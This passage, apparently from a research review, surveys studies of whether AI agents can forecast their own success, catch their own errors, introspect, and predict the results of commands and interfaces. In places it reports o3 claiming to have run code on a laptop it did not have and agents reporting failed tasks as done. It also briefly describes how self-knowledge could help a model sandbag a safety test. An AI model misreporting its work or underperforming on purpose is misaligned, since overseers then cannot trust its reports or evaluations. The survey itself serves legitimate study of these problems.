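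The system card also offers some more ordinary reasons for o3's claims. OpenAI designed o3 to run Python while it reasons, so it may have kept saying it had run code even when it had no tool to do so. It also made more claims overall than its predecessor, o1. On a set of questions about people, o3's accuracy was 59% and its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why.

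These explanations are compatible. The details probably come from human text, because graders would have had no particular reason to reward laptops or weekends. Reward could still affect how often a model claims to have done work that it hasn't. Developers could test this by counting such claims at different stages of training. The claims should already be common before reinforcement learning if human text is the main cause, but should become more common during it if the main cause is reward, especially on tasks where the grader can't check what the model did.

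For 2026 models, *AgentTime* provides some indirect evidence. Even without clues about time, Fable 5.1, Astra and Sol typically misjudged the length of their runs by factors of between 2.6 and 5.4, far less than the factor of thousands between 36 seconds and a weekend. But the agents were asked directly for a number of minutes, so the test would not have detected a model that mentioned a laptop without being asked.

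Models still report work as done when it isn't. The agents with outdated experience in Xu and colleagues' tests nearly always reported failed tasks as done, though they may have believed this because the services had usually accepted their requests. o3's claim about the laptop is harder to excuse, because it had no result from a laptop to misread.

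## Do models know what they can do and when they have erred?

Before an agent restarts a service, its operator might ask how likely the agent is to succeed. To answer well, the agent has to know something about its own abilities as well as the fault. Researchers have tested such forecasts mostly on programming tasks and judge them by calibration and discrimination.

An agent is well calibrated if its estimated chances of success match how often it succeeds. For example, it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to the tasks it will fail.

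An agent can be well calibrated but unable to tell which tasks it will complete, or the reverse. Suppose that agents A and B each attempt ten repairs and complete five. A gave every repair a 50% chance of success, so it was perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the operator choose which repairs to give it. B gave 95% to the five repairs it completed and 85% to the five it failed. Its forecasts were far too high on average, but an operator who gave it only the repairs it rated above 90% would have seen no failures.

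The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the same score that *EvalDetectBench* used for recognising tests. Applied to successes and failures, the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) is

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where p⁺ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and p⁻ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure. A scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and B scores 1. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. A scores 0.25 and B 0.36, so the agent with the better Brier score can still be the less useful one for choosing repairs.

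B's fault is also easier to fix. An operator with a record of B's results can lower B's forecasts, just as they could divide Sol's running-time estimates by three. A's forecasts are identical, so the same kind of adjustment wouldn't help an operator distinguish one repair from another. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but consistently exceeded their success rate, so operators would have to recalibrate it before treating it as a probability.

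### Forecasting success before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. The models had to give their estimates without reasoning first, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating.

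Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could distinguish their likely successes from their likely failures better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success, though among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models would make better decisions after seeing their own failures. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the model's context.

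The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, mainly because they declined more work. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, but its AUROC had not improved, so it had become more selective without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and kept earning almost nothing. The models that improved still forecast success more than half the time.

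The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mostly from inaccurate forecasts. Forecast accuracy matters for misuse as well as for accidents. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that could predict which steps would fail would be more dangerous. A model that deliberately aimed for a low score on a safety test would also need to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, which might reveal that it was underperforming on purpose.

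More recent forecasts have the same fault. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, each with about 9 billion parameters, with the much larger GLM-5.2. The models used a command line for tasks such as configuring systems and fixing software. Each model predicted its chance of success from the task description alone.

| Model | Success rate on TBLite | Overestimate | Success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
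|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not by enough. On one task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another, Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. The difference between their forecasts on the second task suggests that Qwen takes some account of its own ability.

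The small models were also worse at recognising afterwards which attempts had succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 finished attempts by Qwen at each TBLite task and had it choose the one most likely to have passed. GLM-5.2's choice had passed 65% of the time, Tmax's 55% and Qwen's 54%, compared with 42% for a random choice. GLM-5.2 was the only frontier model in the comparison, so these results may not hold for other frontier models.

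### Does more information improve the forecast?

An agent's forecasts might improve partway through a task, once it has seen the files and the results of its first commands. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software, and asked for a new forecast after every tool call.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. At first the Sonnet models got better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, because their confidence rose fastest on the tasks they would complete. Later it also rose on the tasks they would fail, and their AUROC, which measures this discrimination, fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better after submitting their answer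 than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made before a task with judgments of the finished work, using 100 harder programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the model that did the task made each estimate. This copy could read files but not run code.

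| Model | Success rate | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before the task | AUROC after reading the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini's 77% therefore comes from reviewing finished patches (code changes). Its forecasts before the tasks averaged 99%. The reviewer was a copy of the model that had produced the patch, but it read a third-person record, so the review figures show how well a model judges work like its own, not how well an agent remembers or monitors what it did.

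All three models were slightly better at telling success from failure before starting the task than after reading the patch. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may distract a model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a copy of the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a browser setting might be hard to find. Another copy estimated 82% after reading a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

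In the same study, confidence usually fell during a run. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. But it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed, so the drop was of little use for deciding when to stop. In Barkan and colleagues' test, the Claude models instead grew more confident. The two studies used different models and tasks, and in the later one a separate copy of the model did the judging.

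Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on the patches that had failed, but the difference was not significant. One reviewer gave a one-line change that added a field to a search an 85% chance of success. The reviewer asked to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would leave the field out of the results.

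Measuring whether an agent can predict the outcome of a particular attempt is difficult. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that a forecast made during a task can rank above another because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or just because the attempt is near its end, and an ordinary AUROC does not separate these reasons.

Hathidara trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it when its stated confidence at each step matched the eventual result. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the AUROC of these confidence forecasts rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But in two of the environments, a formula that used only the step number and output length did at least as well. When Hathidara corrected for those two factors, the trained agent's forecasts were still informative, while the untrained agent's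 were close to chance.

He also trained agents on their own live attempts. From the first step, they could recognise which tasks they would fail, but they were much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Such an agent could warn its operator that it usually fails to restart a certain kind of service, but might not notice that a particular restart was going wrong.

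### Do models miss errors because they made them?

An agent may overlook an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't check its own work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these causes by giving models the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks the question and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it evidently knows enough to correct the error.

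Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user,

where A_own is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and A_user is the share when the error is in the user's message. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer to 99.7% of very simple questions when the user had made the error, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

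Across 14 open-source models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that they lost nearly two-thirds of the accuracy they had when the user supplied the error. This figure is not the share of their errors that they missed. The tests included the simple questions, school mathematics with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and harder problems with mistakes from real model-written solutions.

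Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models' average accuracy rose from 50% to 96% on the simple questions and from 18% to 80% on the school mathematics. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently have corrected most of these errors, but without an added word they usually carried on as if the answer were right.

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Qwen3-14B can run with or without reasoning. After an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 87%. Reasoning also removed the effect of earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test.

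Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training examples that contain too few corrections. People who write example answers for training rarely leave in a mistake and then correct it. In several widely used datasets for training non-reasoning models, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model also got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it probably learned a habit of checking.

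Tsui also measured the average difference between a model's internal activity after an error in its own reply and after the same error in the user's message. When he shifted the activity after the model's own error towards the activity after the user's, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school mathematics rose from 2% to 31%, compared with 65% when the user had supplied the error. Adding "Wait" produced almost none of this shift, so it must work in some other way.

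These results don't show that the models recognised the error as their own. An error in the user's message comes at the end of a finished turn, after which the model begins a new reply, while an error in the model's reply comes in the middle of text it is still writing. The design can't separate these differences, so Tsui attributes the effect to the model's role in the conversation and not to authorship.

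A later explanation is that the conversation in which a model produced a piece of work biases its review of that work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by inserting 150 errors into 30 programs, documents and scripts and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to review them. The reviews were graded by F1 score, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh review, and Song had excluded one set of these single reviews because its records could not be verified. The evidence that a fresh session helps is therefore weak. Conversation history also can't explain Tsui's result, since it was the same in both versions of his test.

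*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes instead that a model internally amplifies errors it generates, but not errors from outside. Nobody has independently confirmed this theory, and it doesn't explain the difference in Tsui's test, because the experimenter inserted the error as text in both versions and the model generated neither.

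Tsui inserted the errors, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss mistakes in ordinary use. He also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, so they knew enough to correct at least that share. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case a prompt to check again would help little.

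An agent has an advantage over a model answering questions because many of its errors produce an outside message. If a server rejects a restart request, the agent can learn of the problem without checking its own reasoning. Agents are more likely to miss an error when a service accepts a wrong request without returning an error message, as Xu and colleagues' calendar did.

### Can a model predict itself better than an observer can?

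A model might have information about its own tendencies that nobody could infer from records of its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by fine-tuning two models on the same records of how one of them behaved. If only the records mattered, the two models should have predicted that behaviour about equally well.

The questions were simple, such as what the second character of the model's reply would be if it were asked to complete a sentence, or whether it would continue a sequence with an even number. The model had to answer without first writing out the reply or reasoning. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. After GPT-4o had seen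 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, more examples hardly improved its predictions.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude, with no prediction tasks in the training data. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports a property of that answer, such as its second character.

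The ability was narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Even after fine-tuning, they couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of their response. Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This task is closer to those Blandfort and Pawar tested, where frontier models predicted their own behaviour poorly.

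*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some later support. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict what the first model will do next. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, so the advantage can't come entirely from access to written reasoning.

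*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that Binder and colleagues' result might reflect differences between the two models rather than introspection. Without fine-tuning the models, it asked them questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical and compared their judgments with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. Van Duijn and colleagues report that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. On this view, a model predicts itself well because it is good at predicting similar models, and it is most similar to itself.

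Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder and colleagues showed privileged access but deny that this amounts to monitoring one's own states. A model that simulates its answer is using its ordinary ability to answer, and need not represent anything about how it does so. They also re-examined experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects the alteration. Four open-weight models often reported an alteration when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may have detected that something was unusual rather than that someone had altered their activity.

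This dispute matters less for an agent's practical knowledge. If an agent could reliably simulate its next command, it would know what it was about to do, whether or not it was monitoring itself.

### Predicting an action and predicting its effect

An agent that knows what it will do may still not know what will happen. Its chance of success on a one-step job is

P(success) = Σ_a P(a | agent) × P(success | do(a)),

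where P(a | agent) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, and P(success | do(a)) is the probability that the action works when this agent takes it.

Any special access the agent has to itself could help it only with P(a | agent). Suppose it foresees with certainty that it will send a restart command, but wrongly assumes that it has administrator rights. With the figures from the earlier restart example, it will forecast a 90% chance of success when its real chance is 10%. Introspection won't correct this mistake, so the agent has to check its permissions. Binder and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model predicting what answer it will give and predicting whether that answer is true, since the truth depends on something the model can't access directly.

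The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured could come from either of two errors. A model might wrongly predict which program it will write, or it might predict the program correctly but not realize that the program will fail the tests. The models' forecasts don't distinguish these errors. Records of the model's own choices would help with the first, and better knowledge of how the program will behave would help with the second.

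In a longer job, the agent also needs to predict the effects of its commands to predict its own later actions. Its second command depends on the server's reply to the first, so to predict its tenth command, it would have to predict the first nine replies.

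## How well do models predict what a particular tool or interface will do?

Researchers usually use recorded sessions to test how well a model predicts the result of a single command or click. They give the model the current state, such as the text in a terminal or a description of a web page, and the action somebody took next. The model predicts the next state, and the researchers compare its prediction with the recording. In easier tests the model picks the real next state from two candidates, and in harder ones it writes the whole result.

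A model can mispredict what an interface will do because it doesn't know how the interface works in general. For example, it might not know that a certain command stops a service before starting it again. A model can also know the interface well but not see something that affects the result, such as a full disk, a changed setting or the account's permissions. Reading the manual can help with the first problem but not the second, because a manual doesn't describe the current state of a particular system.

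We can separate these errors by asking how well a perfect predictor would do with the same prompt. Let c be the part of the state that the model sees, a the action and o the reply. A perfect predictor would always choose the likeliest reply, so its accuracy would be

A_max = E[max_o P(o | c, a)],

where E is the average over the cases in the test. If the model's accuracy is A, then A_max − A is the error that better knowledge of the interface could remove. The rest, 1 − A_max, will remain until the model sees more of the state.

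Suppose that 80% of the restart commands in a test came from accounts with permission to restart services, and that the server accepted only those commands. If the prompt doesn't show the account's permissions, A_max is 80%, and a model can reach it by always predicting success. But that model would be wrong every time about an agent whose account lacks permission.

### Single steps and whole procedures

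*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that are now old. One test gave each model a web page, an action and two candidates for the next page. The candidates were the real next page and the page from the same session with the most similar wording. There were 100 questions, and guessing would have been right half the time.

In another test, the models saw the goal and first screen of each of 40 tasks and wrote a plan for the whole procedure. A language model judged whether each plan matched a tutorial for the task's website or program, including button names and step order.

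| Model | Chose the real next page | Plan matched, without tutorials | Plan matched, with tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 65% | 95% |

We expect some decline over a long procedure even if a model predicts late steps as well as early ones. If each prediction has an 86% chance of being right and the errors are independent, five in a row will all be right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵). But the tests by Mei and colleagues don't measure this rate of decline, because choosing between two pages is easier than writing a plan, and because a plan can differ from the tutorial and still work.

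The large gain from tutorials is partly a result of how the judge marked the plans. It compared them with tutorials, so giving the models tutorials also gave them the answers.

Better evidence comes from agents that had to complete tasks. In the R-WoM system, the agent proposes several actions, and a language model with relevant tutorials in its context predicts the outcome of each. The model then ranks the outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the best one. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 28% to 39% on 87 desktop tasks and from 29% to 35% on 113 web tasks. Predicting outcomes without the tutorials raised it to only 31% on the desktop tasks and 32% on the web tasks. Giving the agent the tutorials without predicted outcomes didn't help on the desktop tasks but raised its success rate to 33% on the web tasks.

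In one task, an agent had to copy an image to the user's cursor position in a document. Without a tutorial, it lost the cursor's position and got stuck. With one, it used the program's "Insert Image" command, which left the cursor in place. A written tutorial was enough to fix this failure because it supplied a fact about the program that is the same for every user.

Tutorials also helped the model look further ahead. Without them, success declined when the model imagined more than two steps, while with them it peaked at about three. Mei and colleagues had chosen tasks that had tutorials, but they also tried the method where tutorials were scarce, using 2,000 published recordings of other computer tasks to produce about 1,300 tutorials. These raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on desktop tasks from 46% to 49%, so even recordings of different tasks helped somewhat once they were turned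 into general instructions.

### Training a model on millions of replies

Developers can train a model on the replies themselves instead of retrieving tutorials. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two models on more than ten million recorded sessions covering terminals, coding tools, tool servers, web search, browsers, Android phones and desktop computers.

Most of the actions came from AI agents working through automatically generated tasks on machines the researchers had set up. Other sessions came from the development of the team's earlier models, and some were public recordings of terminal sessions and logs of agents' tool calls. The researchers removed the agents' reasoning and kept only the actions and replies.

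These are still third-person records for an agent that later uses such a model. Zuo and colleagues print an example terminal prompt in which the session runs as root, the Linux account with full rights. If most of the terminal sessions ran as root, the model will have learned mainly what commands do for that account.

To test the models, the researchers collected 2,170 replies from real sessions by five agents. GPT-5.2 scored each predicted reply against the real one for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7, GPT-5.4 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 57.8. The model that Qwen-AgentWorld was built from scored 54.7, so the training helped, but it put the model only slightly ahead of the best general models. These scores rate quality, so a 58 doesn't mean that 58% of the replies were right.

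Factual accuracy was the weakest part, and web search results were the hardest replies to predict, with a best score of 38. These results depend on what is on the web at that moment, which a model can't work out from the query.

The scoring made allowances for state that the models had no access to. The judge required an exact match for content such as the result of a calculation, but accepted any plausible version number for software already on the machine. This leniency is fair for a model meant to simulate a realistic computer. But an agent may need the actual version, because its next command might work only in some versions.

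Good predictions often combine general knowledge with something the model has seen in the session. In one example, the model had to predict the result of a command that fetched data from a server on the same machine and passed it to a formatting program. The model had seen in the session that Node.js, which the server needed, was missing. From general knowledge of how these tools work, it worked out that the server had never started, that the fetch would fail silently because of an option in the command, and that the formatting program would receive nothing and report a particular error.

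### The mail server

Zuo and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on next-state prediction. Whenever the agent's reasoning on command-line tasks predicted what would happen, they compared the prediction with the reply the agent then received. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after.

The agent was predicting replies to its own commands, so this result is more direct evidence of what models know about the effects of their own actions than the tests with recorded sessions. It suggests that practice on recorded sessions can improve an agent's predictions about its own commands. However, the figures exclude all steps where the agent made no explicit prediction, and the trained agent may have chosen commands with more predictable results.

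In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list that people could join by writing to a special address. The mail server, Postfix, had to pass these messages to a program called Mailman. Both before and after the training, the agent added a rule that routed the list's mail to Mailman, but Postfix still rejected the messages because it didn't recognise the address as a local user.

Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that Postfix would apply the routing rule before checking the recipient, which would have made the rule enough. It went back and forth between routing, alias and relay settings until it ran out of time.

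After the training, the agent predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first and reject the message before reaching the routing rule, so it added the mailing list's addresses to the table of local recipients. Postfix then accepted the messages, and the agent passed all the task's tests.

The agent needed one fact about this server, that Postfix treated the address's domain as local. Its knowledge of the order in which Postfix does things had changed. That order is the same for anyone with those settings, so an experienced administrator could have told the agent what it was.

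### Predicting a program's output

Programs that train machine-learning models can take hours to run, so an agent would save a lot of time if it could predict which ones will crash. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 497,056 such programs and their results. The fine-tuned model reads a program, a list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts what the terminal will show, including any error message and the program's validation score, which measures how well the model trained by the program does on data kept out of training.

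On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, the trained model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The better of two much larger models, which had no such training, was right 41.1% of the time. A language model judged the matches, and in a separate check it agreed with human judgments 96.7% of the time.

Ko and colleagues also tried copying the result of the most similar program in the training data. The copied validation score was within 5% of the real one in 55.6% of cases, compared with 78.1% for MLE-World's prediction. The copied terminal output matched only 28% of the time. Programs for the same task tend to get similar scores, but changing one line can determine whether a program crashes and with what error. So a single record was a poor guide to what a slightly different program would do, although the model learned a lot from half a million records about which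 changes matter.

Much of this knowledge was specific to the tasks. On three tasks left out of training, MLE-World was 53.3% accurate, compared with 42.1% for the better of the larger models.

The errors also depended on what the model's input contained. The model predicted every syntax error in the test, because these are visible in the code. It was worst at predicting timeouts. To predict these, it had to estimate running time from an input that described the software and the data but not the hardware.

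MLE-World was more accurate when it was more confident, so Ko and colleagues had the harness skip many runs whose results MLE-World predicted with high confidence. The harness still ran any program that seemed likely to beat the best score so far. This cut running time by 30–40% with little change in the quality of the agent's solutions.

Five models wrote the programs in the training data, and Qwen3.5-4B itself wrote about a quarter of them. The input didn't need to include the author, and it didn't, because a program behaves the same way on the same machine whoever wrote it. To predict the effects of actions like this, an agent needs to know about the program and the machine, not about itself. In the earlier example, the author did matter, because the engineer's colleague approved his code change quickly out of trust in him.

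### Looking before predicting

More training can't give a model information about a file it hasn't seen. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, therefore argue that a fixed prompt is the wrong basis for predictions about large systems. A company's workspace may hold millions of files, and whoever prepares the prompt has to choose among them before knowing which ones matter. In their method, the predictor looks up information itself, using tools that can read the system but not change it. It can take up to six such steps before each prediction. It can also run short Python programs, for example to work out what a document would contain after an edit.

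The advantage of looking is greatest when one fact leads to another. A customer's record may show which account to check, the account may show which policy applies, and the policy may point to an exception that decides the reply. Suppose that there are D such links and K possible items to read at each. A predictor that reads one item at a time needs at most D + 1 reads. Li and colleagues prove that a predictor that has to choose everything in advance needs at least

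(1 − δ − 1/β) K^D

reads, where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the number of bits in the information it needs. With three links, ten possibilities at each, δ = 0.1 and β = 10, that is 800 reads instead of 4. The proof assumes that nothing indicates in advance which items matter. In practice, file names and search tools often give some indication, so the difference would usually be smaller.

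To test the method, Li and colleagues had agents plan customer-service, app and office tasks using predicted replies, then checked whether the chosen plan worked in the real environment. Success rates averaged 40 percentage points higher when the predictor could look than when it worked from a single prompt. On the easiest app tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate with one plan rose from 21% to 82%. The predictor that could look also beat the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model by an average of 12 points, despite having no special training.

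These figures measure completed tasks rather than correct predictions. They may also include some easy cases, because when the planned action is a lookup, the predictor can carry it out and return the real answer. Predicting the result of an action that changes something is harder, and the averages don't separate the two kinds of action.

An agent about to restart a service could use this method to check its permissions first, but it would have to do so through its own account. If the harness gave the predictor administrator access, the predictor might read files that the agent can't open and wrongly predict that the agent will succeed.

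### Agents with a perfect simulator

Even perfect predictions help an agent only if it asks for them and acts on them sensibly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment, where they could test an action before taking it. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles.

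The copy hardly helped. Average success fell for six of the models, by up to 8 percentage points, and the largest gain was 2 points. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake but by only one point overall.

Many of the models seldom used the copy. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Using it more often did not solve the problem, since Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and its performance fell the most. Requiring the models to simulate each action before taking it made their results even worse. Qian and colleagues found that agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and that they tended to use a simulation to confirm an action they already favoured when comparing several actions would have been more useful.

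The study's design may account for part of the loss, because each simulated action used one of the agent's limited number of steps and left fewer for real actions. The study included no software tasks and no models from Anthropic or Google, and GPT-5 now has much stronger successors.

Predictions helped more in R-WoM and MLE-World, where the agent didn't have to decide how to use them. The harness collected predictions about several candidates and used a fixed procedure to choose among them. The tasks and models were different, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some agents need help using predictions as well as getting them.

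### Who is acting in these tests?

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, assumes for simplicity that an agent always has the same ways of observing and acting. If agents differ in their interfaces or tools, he adds a variable b for this. The prediction then becomes

P(o | s, a, b),

where s is the full state of the environment. For an agent on a server, b could include its harness and the account that it uses.

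The studies of R-WoM, Qwen-AgentWorld, MLE-World and predictors that gather their own information vary the task, the interface, the predictor or the information it receives. They rarely vary b while keeping the interface the same, so a high average score doesn't show that a model would predict a different reply for a restricted account. The agent in the mail-server experiment predicted the effects of its own commands, but the experiment compared two versions of the agent, not two accounts.

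A more direct test would send the same restart command to two identical servers, using an account with permission to restart services on one and an account without it on the other. The model would predict each server's reply before the command was sent. If it predicted success for both accounts even when the prompt listed their permissions, it would not be applying what it had read about permissions. If it predicted both replies correctly with the list but not when it had to look up the permissions, it would know what permissions do but not that it should check them. The experimenters could also keep the account the same and change the harness, for example by shortening the time limit on commands.

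However, the agent would not find everything by looking. For example, a limit on commands per minute may be in a file that the agent doesn't have permission to read, so the agent might learn of the limit only when the server blocks its account.

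## Can a model trained on others' records learn its own situation by trying things?

An agent without permission to read a server's command limit can look for it by sending commands slowly at first and speeding up until the server rejects them. It has probably read many accounts of engineers finding such limits on other machines, though it may have read nothing about this server's limit.

This suggests a position between Sutton's and Patel's, in which a model learns from other people's records how to find things out, and gets the facts those records lack from a few trials in its own setting.

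### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues give an argument for this position. Suppose that an expert deals with many systems, each with n variables that may affect one another. The expert always begins by setting every variable in turn and watching what else changes:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ).

The expert then uses the results to choose the intervention that best achieves some goal. A model that imitates the expert can repeat the opening routine in an unfamiliar system, because the routine is always the same. This gives the model the evidence it needs to work out how the new system behaves, even if nothing in its training behaved that way. Experiments must test whether the model will interpret that evidence correctly.

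Their main experiment used a small neural network and five variables, A to E. The links between the variables changed in every episode. The network had five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and see what happened to the others. It then had to make one named variable as high as possible. It learned entirely from recordings of an expert program and took no actions of its own during training.

In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E came through D, and in the hardest version the best way to raise E was to set D itself. The network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's significantly better than did any of the cruder methods that could have earned some of this reward, such as repeating whichever test had given E its highest value.

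Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested other networks that could only watch the variables change on their own before choosing. These did better than networks that saw nothing beforehand, but much worse than networks that could intervene. If D and E rise together, an observer can't easily tell whether D raises E or A raises both.

The network also needed varied examples. Its training episodes included 1,277 different arrangements of links. With 428, it performed less well on new arrangements, and with 195 it performed poorly. In a larger version of the task with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, the network learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

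Unlike the expert who knew which box held the prize, this one starts each episode without knowing the links. It picks its first test at random and learns from results that also appear in the recording. It therefore has little hidden knowledge that a network copying it could mistake for its own.

### What explanations add

Explanations can supply information that a record of actions leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues showed this with a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode only one of these features counts, and the player is rewarded for choosing the object that is unique in it. In one set of training data, the rewarding object was always unique in all three features, so a network couldn't learn from the actions and rewards which one mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape in a test where a different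 object was unique in each feature. By the same reasoning, a post that says "I restarted it because the log showed a hung process" is more useful to an agent than one that reports only the restart.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried a text version of the game on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model could change one feature of an object, see whether choosing that object brought a reward, and repeat this twice with new objects before its final choice. In the four worked games in its prompt, the reward always depended on one of the same two features, but in the test game it depended on the third.

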